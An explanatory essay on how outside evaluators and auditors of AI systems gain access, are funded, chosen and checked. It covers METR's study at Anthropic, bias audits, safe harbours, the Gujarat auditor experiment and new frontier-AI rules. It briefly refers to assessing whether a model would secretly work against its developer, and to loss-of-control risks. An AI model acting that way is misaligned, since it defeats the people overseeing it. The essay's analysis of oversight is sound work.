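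METR's access was most useful for explaining the acceleration and checking Anthropic's account. Nobody could rule out computing power as the cause without the company's records. METR also compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

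Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. For example, METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it isn't confident in this conclusion. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so other experts can't check it.

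Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what is driving the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

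Both of his reasons are plausible, but they support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. It isn't clear how that would have influenced the company, since rapid progress might attract some investors and frighten others.

Readers who can't see the evidence also can't tell how close the evaluators came to a different conclusion. METR's team had some internal disagreements and uncertainty, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to a regulator, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. A regulator could then judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions without competitors seeing that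 evidence.

(Some doubts about the estimate have nothing to do with redaction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.)

McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded evaluator programme and is separate from it. METR's next reports from Anthropic should therefore show whether the new terms make a difference. If Anthropic can redact only the three categories that UA.News lists, it will have to leave in a lot of evidence that would help a competitor.

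### Outsiders who audit for bias and consumer harm

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI mostly study alignment, safeguards and dangerous capabilities. People who audit products for bias or consumer harm seldom get internal access to a company, except for those doing legally required audits. Harvey and colleagues tested Amazon's shopping chatbot through the public app, and *Gender Shades* examined publicly sold services.

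These auditors don't have to negotiate over redactions, because the company hasn't told them anything confidential. Harvey and colleagues could publish every failure they found. But they had no records of real conversations, so they couldn't say how many shoppers had received a wrong answer because of their dialect.

Employee-like access might not help ethics practitioners much either. METR can't see customer data at Anthropic, and an ethics practitioner would need that data to find out whether immigrants get worse answers in practice. Anthropic has a good reason to protect its customers' conversations, but this means even its most trusted evaluator has to study harm to users indirectly. A practitioner assessing the bank's chatbot would do better to ask the bank, which has the conversations and knows which customers complained.

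Outsiders who use public interfaces also face terms of service, which often forbid automated queries, fake accounts and attempts to get around safeguards. An auditor may need all three, for example to send thousands of questions, apply for a job under two different names, or test how easily a chatbot reveals someone's account balance. The company can end the audit by closing her account, even if it doesn't have a good case in court. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising with data from volunteers' browsers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy.

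The risk of prosecution in the United States has fallen. Academics who wanted to test employment websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers feared that breaking the sites' terms would be a crime under the federal law against hacking. In 2020, a federal judge held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that it would not be. In 2022, the Department of Justice adopted a policy of not charging people under that law for good-faith security research. But the policy is about finding security flaws, so it is unclear how much it would help someone who tests a hiring tool for racial bias. Neither the ruling nor the policy stops a company from suing for breach of contract.

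In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI developers to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. The paper suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, to stop companies from favouring friendly researchers.

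Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours, from both developers and governments, but only for people who follow established best practices. They worry about a liability gap, in which nobody is responsible when a careless test causes harm. An auditor who bypasses a model's safeguards and publishes working instructions for fraud shouldn't escape responsibility by calling it research. But outside audits of chatbots are new enough that people may disagree about best practice, and a company could use a strict definition to exclude its critics.

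РБК-Україна reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access to models and protection from company retaliation. Safe harbours would provide the protection but not the access. An auditor could test the bank's chatbot without fear of losing her account, but she still couldn't see what it told other people.

### Access to data under European law

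The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further by giving researchers a right to certain data. This right applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Researchers have two ways to get data from these companies. Those who meet conditions such as independence from commercial interests can ask for publicly visible data, such as posts, without collecting it page by page. Since October 2025, researchers at research organisations can also apply through a national regulator for non-public data. They must show that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU, including discrimination and other effects on fundamental rights, or to assess what the company is doing about those risks.

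The rules for non-public data differ sharply from the agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI. A company can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data, and the regulator decides whether to change the request. The researchers must make their results public free of charge. They must also keep the data secure and protect personal information, so access doesn't entitle them to publish the data itself.

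The right is only useful if companies comply. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. The first very large platforms, including X, had been subject to these duties since August 2023, so a doctoral student with a three-year grant could easily have run out of time before the fine.

The law also covers only some of the products that ethics practitioners assess. Amazon's store is a designated platform, so a European team might be able to request data about its shopping chatbot if they can connect their questions to a systemic risk. The bank isn't a platform, so nobody can use the Act to see its chatbot's conversations or its hiring tool's decisions. EU data protection law entitles rejected applicants to request their own records, and an outsider could ask them to do so and then compare the records they choose to share.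 That would be slow, and the applicants who take part may not be typical, but the bank couldn't prevent it by refusing to sign an access agreement.

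## Who pays, chooses and checks the assessors

An assessor who can see everything may still write a soft report, because the company she assesses is often also her customer. Suppose a firm audits the bank's hiring tool for bias once a year and charges $20,000. If its reports are lenient, the bank has a 90% chance of hiring it again each year, and if they are strict, a 50% chance. With a yearly chance of renewal *r*, the firm can expect

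$$r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

further audits, which comes to nine for a lenient firm and one for a strict firm. Strictness therefore costs the firm eight audits, or $160,000. These figures are invented, but the pressure doesn't depend on them. Nobody at the bank has to ask for a favour, since the auditor will notice which clients come back.

Evaluators who charge nothing feel a similar pressure, because they depend on developers for access. Companies share their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", one interviewee says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). He blames this dependence for short testing windows and limited access.

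### What happened when factories stopped paying their auditors

The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and the plants hired and paid their own auditors.

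The rules were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator, which they had to renew every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Plants in the usual system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

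The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system:

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at whatever price it could get | A central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% |
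| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants in the usual system, without warning the auditors. At these plants, 29% of audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%.

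Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, they found that firms reported more truthfully about plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from the new system attracting more honest firms.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. Those plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

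The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If the bank could no longer choose or pay its auditor, the auditor would no longer lose eight future audits by being strict. But she could still take the fee and make up the numbers, unless someone might repeat her work. Re-checks alone would also be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still attract clients.

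### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. The basic incentive surely exists elsewhere, but AI audits differ in ways that would make the Gujarat remedy harder to copy.

In Gujarat, a second team could retest the same chimney with the same equipment, typically ten days later. A bias audit of a hiring tool is nearly as easy to repeat, because anyone with the same records should calculate the same impact ratio. But two honest teams could disagree about whether a model would secretly work against its developer, so a disagreement wouldn't prove that either had been lenient. The Gujarat system would therefore suit many ethics audits better than alignment assessments.

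Re-checks also work best when auditors produce many results. If a Gujarat auditor takes 50 readings and falsifies 29% of them, colleges that repeat ten have only about a 3% chance of catching nothing (0.71 to the tenth power). If an AI evaluator writes five reports a year, each with a 20% chance of a re-check, the chance that nobody re-checks any of them is one in three.

Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. In the first year, 42 firms audited plants in the study, and more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use. NPR reports one estimate that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, and few of them could assess both a model's biological knowledge and its tendency to deceive. Finally, Gujarat had legal pollution limits and a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off, whereas an accurate report about a frontier model may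 not lead to any action.

### Where the money comes from

Bias auditors mostly sell their services to the companies they audit. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) is an unusually open example. Pymetrics, which sold hiring software, paid researchers at Northeastern University to audit it, and Pymetrics employees co-wrote the paper. The audit checked whether the software met the four-fifths rule in the way Pymetrics claimed, and found that it did. It didn't examine whether the software picked people who would be good at the job, which might matter more to a rejected applicant. A paying client can influence an audit by agreeing with the auditors on what to examine, even if it doesn't interfere with the findings.

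The money for testing frontier models comes from more mixed sources. CNBC (2026) reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million from investors. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly to embed staff from Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and says it did so because the work is important and urgent. NPR points out that Accenture has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and the two companies' press releases about the evaluation didn't mention the conflict. If that deal is worth more than the evaluation, Accenture could lose more than its evaluation fee by writing a harsh report. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position when it audited the energy company Enron, which also paid it millions for consulting.

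METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It says its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and that it has never taken funding from an AI company. It took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute.

METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. CNBC reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since donors may spread a commitment over several years, but METR is clearly no longer short of money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers. Developers want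 the same people and can pay them more.

METR's donation rules have also become stricter. Barnes once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier AI company.

METR still has ties to AI developers. Developers give METR extensive free use of their models, and METR has disclosed that this and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship" with them. NPR reports that METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links to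 people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*.

A competent evaluator would be hard to staff without any such ties. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That seems right, and it applies to ethics teams too. But personal ties, which don't appear in a list of donors, can make people gentle with one another even when no money changes hands.

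### Developers still choose

Even a well-funded evaluator needs the developer's invitation to test a model before release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra's biological capabilities before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but got only four. Under the standard SecureBio was using, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Palisade Research, another evaluator, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

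Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse bad terms, but the developer can then invite someone less demanding or release the model with no outside test. Extra donations don't change this much. They let METR refuse bad terms without going bankrupt, but it would then have no findings.

### Proposals for pooled or public money

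Anthropic says that in the long term, funding for evaluators should come "from pooled or government sources". Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe how a pool might work. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They cite capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, so a company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. An independent non-profit would manage the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also move assessors to another company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference.

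This would copy the first two changes in Gujarat, and it could easily be extended to re-checks. However, there are several objections:

- A pool makes an assessor less dependent on one company but not on the industry. If five developers supply all the money, an assessor who embarrasses all five may worry about next year's budget.
- Companies can stop paying into a voluntary fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could start it, which is practical but gives the industry a say in the rules from the beginning.
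- The fund can choose an assessor, but the developer still controls the model. It could give the fund's assessor four days, just as OpenAI did with SecureBio.
- Money can't quickly produce experienced evaluators, as METR has found.

A compulsory levy, with a legal right of access, would deal with the second and third objections. Governments could also pay directly, but a government that wants its companies to win an AI race may be reluctant to fund unfavourable findings about them, and a new administration can cancel the budget. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has published unflattering results about a leading model, so public funding can work, at least while ministers support it.

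Koivula and Tlaie take inspiration from Germany's TÜV inspection associations. The first grew out of a group of more than 20 entrepreneurs who began inspecting steam boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. A brewer whose boiler exploded lost his own brewery, but much of the damage from a misused AI model would fall on people unconnected to its developer. AI developers therefore have less reason to pay for strict inspections voluntarily.

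Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed another approach from finance, an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the idea in an essay, comparing the body to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is funded largely by fees from the firms it supervises, but brokers have to belong to it and a federal regulator supervises it. If an AI body lacked those two features, its members could leave and no regulator would check its work.

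### New York City's law on hiring tools

A legal duty to have an audit should help, since a company can no longer avoid bad news by not commissioning one. New York City has tried this for ethics audits with Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers employers that use software to score or screen job candidates. They must have had an independent bias audit within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two.

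The law sets no minimum impact ratio. If the bank's tool had a ratio of 0.70, the bank could publish that figure and keep using the tool, although it might still lose a lawsuit under other discrimination laws. The auditor can't be someone who helped build, sell or use the tool, or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor may choose and pay the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat's usual system.

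*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits, or about 5%, and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers were not necessarily breaking the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its recruiters rely on the tool too little for the law to apply, or may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, and the researchers call this "null compliance".

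Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean that most hiring tools are fair by this measure, but employers with bad results also have the most reason not to publish them. Suppose 100 employers have audits, and 60 pass the four-fifths rule while 40 fail. If 15 of the employers that pass publish their results, but only one of those that fail does, about 94% of the published audits will show a pass, compared with 60% of all the audits.

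Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that broke the law every day for a year could in theory owe more than half a million dollars. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and applicants who didn't know a tool was being used were unlikely to complain about it.

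The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement in December 2025. The department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years, and the city's hotline operators misdirected most of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. These were only possible cases, partly because of the same uncertainty about which tools the law covers. Still, the review is New York's nearest equivalent to a Gujarat re-check, and it suggests the first inspection missed a good deal.

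### Rules for frontier developers

Newer rules mostly concern the companies that build frontier models. The table compares them with New York City's law:

| | Who picks the auditor | Standard | What the public gets | Whose questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | The employer or the tool's vendor | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | A summary of the results | Ethics practitioners' |
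| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with its obligations | A summary of the audit | Mostly alignment researchers' |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Probably the developer, from verifiers the state has approved | Safety criteria under a new state framework | A register of AI auditors | Mostly alignment researchers' for SB 813; possibly both for AB 1405 |
| EU code of practice | The developer | The code's rules for assessing systemic risks | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce risk | Mostly alignment researchers' |
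| White House Accord | The company | The company's own safety practices | No stated duty to publish | Mostly alignment researchers' |

The assessed company chooses, or probably chooses, its own assessor in every row of the table. None of these rules provides for paying auditors from a central fund, assigning them at random or repeating a sample of their work.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 2028, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, the institute that Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing, supported the bill. A compliance audit checks whether a company has met its obligations. If the main obligation is to follow a safety plan that the company wrote itself, the easiest way to pass is to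 write a modest plan. The law would cover the developer of the model behind the bank's chatbot but not the bank.

In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills, one setting up a framework for independent verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. The policy non-profit Fathom had proposed in 2025 that a government license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Anthropic backed both bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them on the day Newsom signed them.

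NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators for large developers but doesn't require them, while Koivula and Tlaie say that the accompanying code of practice requires independent assessment in some cases. Both can be right, because signing the code is voluntary and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the Act. A developer that signs must bring in qualified outside evaluators for its riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception is understandable given the shortage of evaluators, but it weakens the requirement most in the areas with the fewest experts. The code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. An ethics practitioner would have something to add on manipulation, and developers also have to consider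 other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

Six companies signed the White House Accord, a one-page document, on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means a company can drop its auditor without breaking any law.

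Federal legislation could replace much of this. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, would create licensed verification organisations nationally, and OpenAI supports that part of it. Wiblin, a critic of Anthropic's approach, writes in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the company has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring independent evaluations. A company could reasonably prefer one national rule to many state ones. But if Congress overrode the Illinois law before 2028 without imposing an equivalent duty, the audit requirement would end before anyone had carried out an audit.

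These rules mostly leave out ordinary harms to customers. Local Law 144 covers the bank's hiring tool, but no rule in the table would require anyone to check whether the bank's chatbot gives worse answers to immigrants. The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk but generally lets the provider carry out the required assessment itself.

### Who checks the assessors

Even a careful company may struggle to pick a good auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field scan by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, included a survey of 152 people in or near auditing and interviews with ten industry leaders. It recommends compulsory independent audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and a role for the people most likely to be harmed. It also recommends formally evaluating auditors and perhaps accrediting them. Two years later, Freedom to Tinker reported from a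 workshop that Raji still saw little standardisation of audits and certification, and little accountability for the companies audited.

Local Law 144 didn't settle who counts as an auditor. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved with the law for *Auditing Work* (2024). The interviewees disagreed so widely about what makes an auditor legitimate that the researchers describe four auditor roles. A law firm's statistician and a team that examines how recruiters use a tool may both sell a "bias audit", and an employer that wants a simple one will probably choose the statistician.

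Frontier evaluators have begun to write their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) says that METR staff contributed to it. Evaluators who adopt AEF-1 answer questions about their conflicts of interest and working conditions. Readers know from these answers that SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra. The standard didn't get SecureBio more time, but readers can better judge how much confidence to place in its result.

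Licensing is a more familiar solution, and it would at least keep out incompetent assessors. However, every auditor in Gujarat's usual system had a licence, and 29% of their audits still falsely reported a reading as within the limit. Neither limits on how long a firm could keep a client nor the threat of losing the licence prevented this. California's register and the proposed federal licences could have the same weakness unless someone also repeats some of the assessments.

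American financial auditing has more supervision than that. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. But companies still hire and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives, despite repeated calls for one. Attempts to make that change first in AI will probably meet strong resistance.

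Re-checks may be an easier place to start, because companies could keep their own auditors. New York City could take one in five published bias audits, obtain the underlying records and pay another firm to recalculate the ratios, which would probably take days rather than months. Re-checking an alignment assessment would be harder, because a second team would need access to the same model and confidential evidence, and each extra team gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to some public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. A regulator that received the unredacted report could instead have its own specialists rerun a few tests on the developer's premises.
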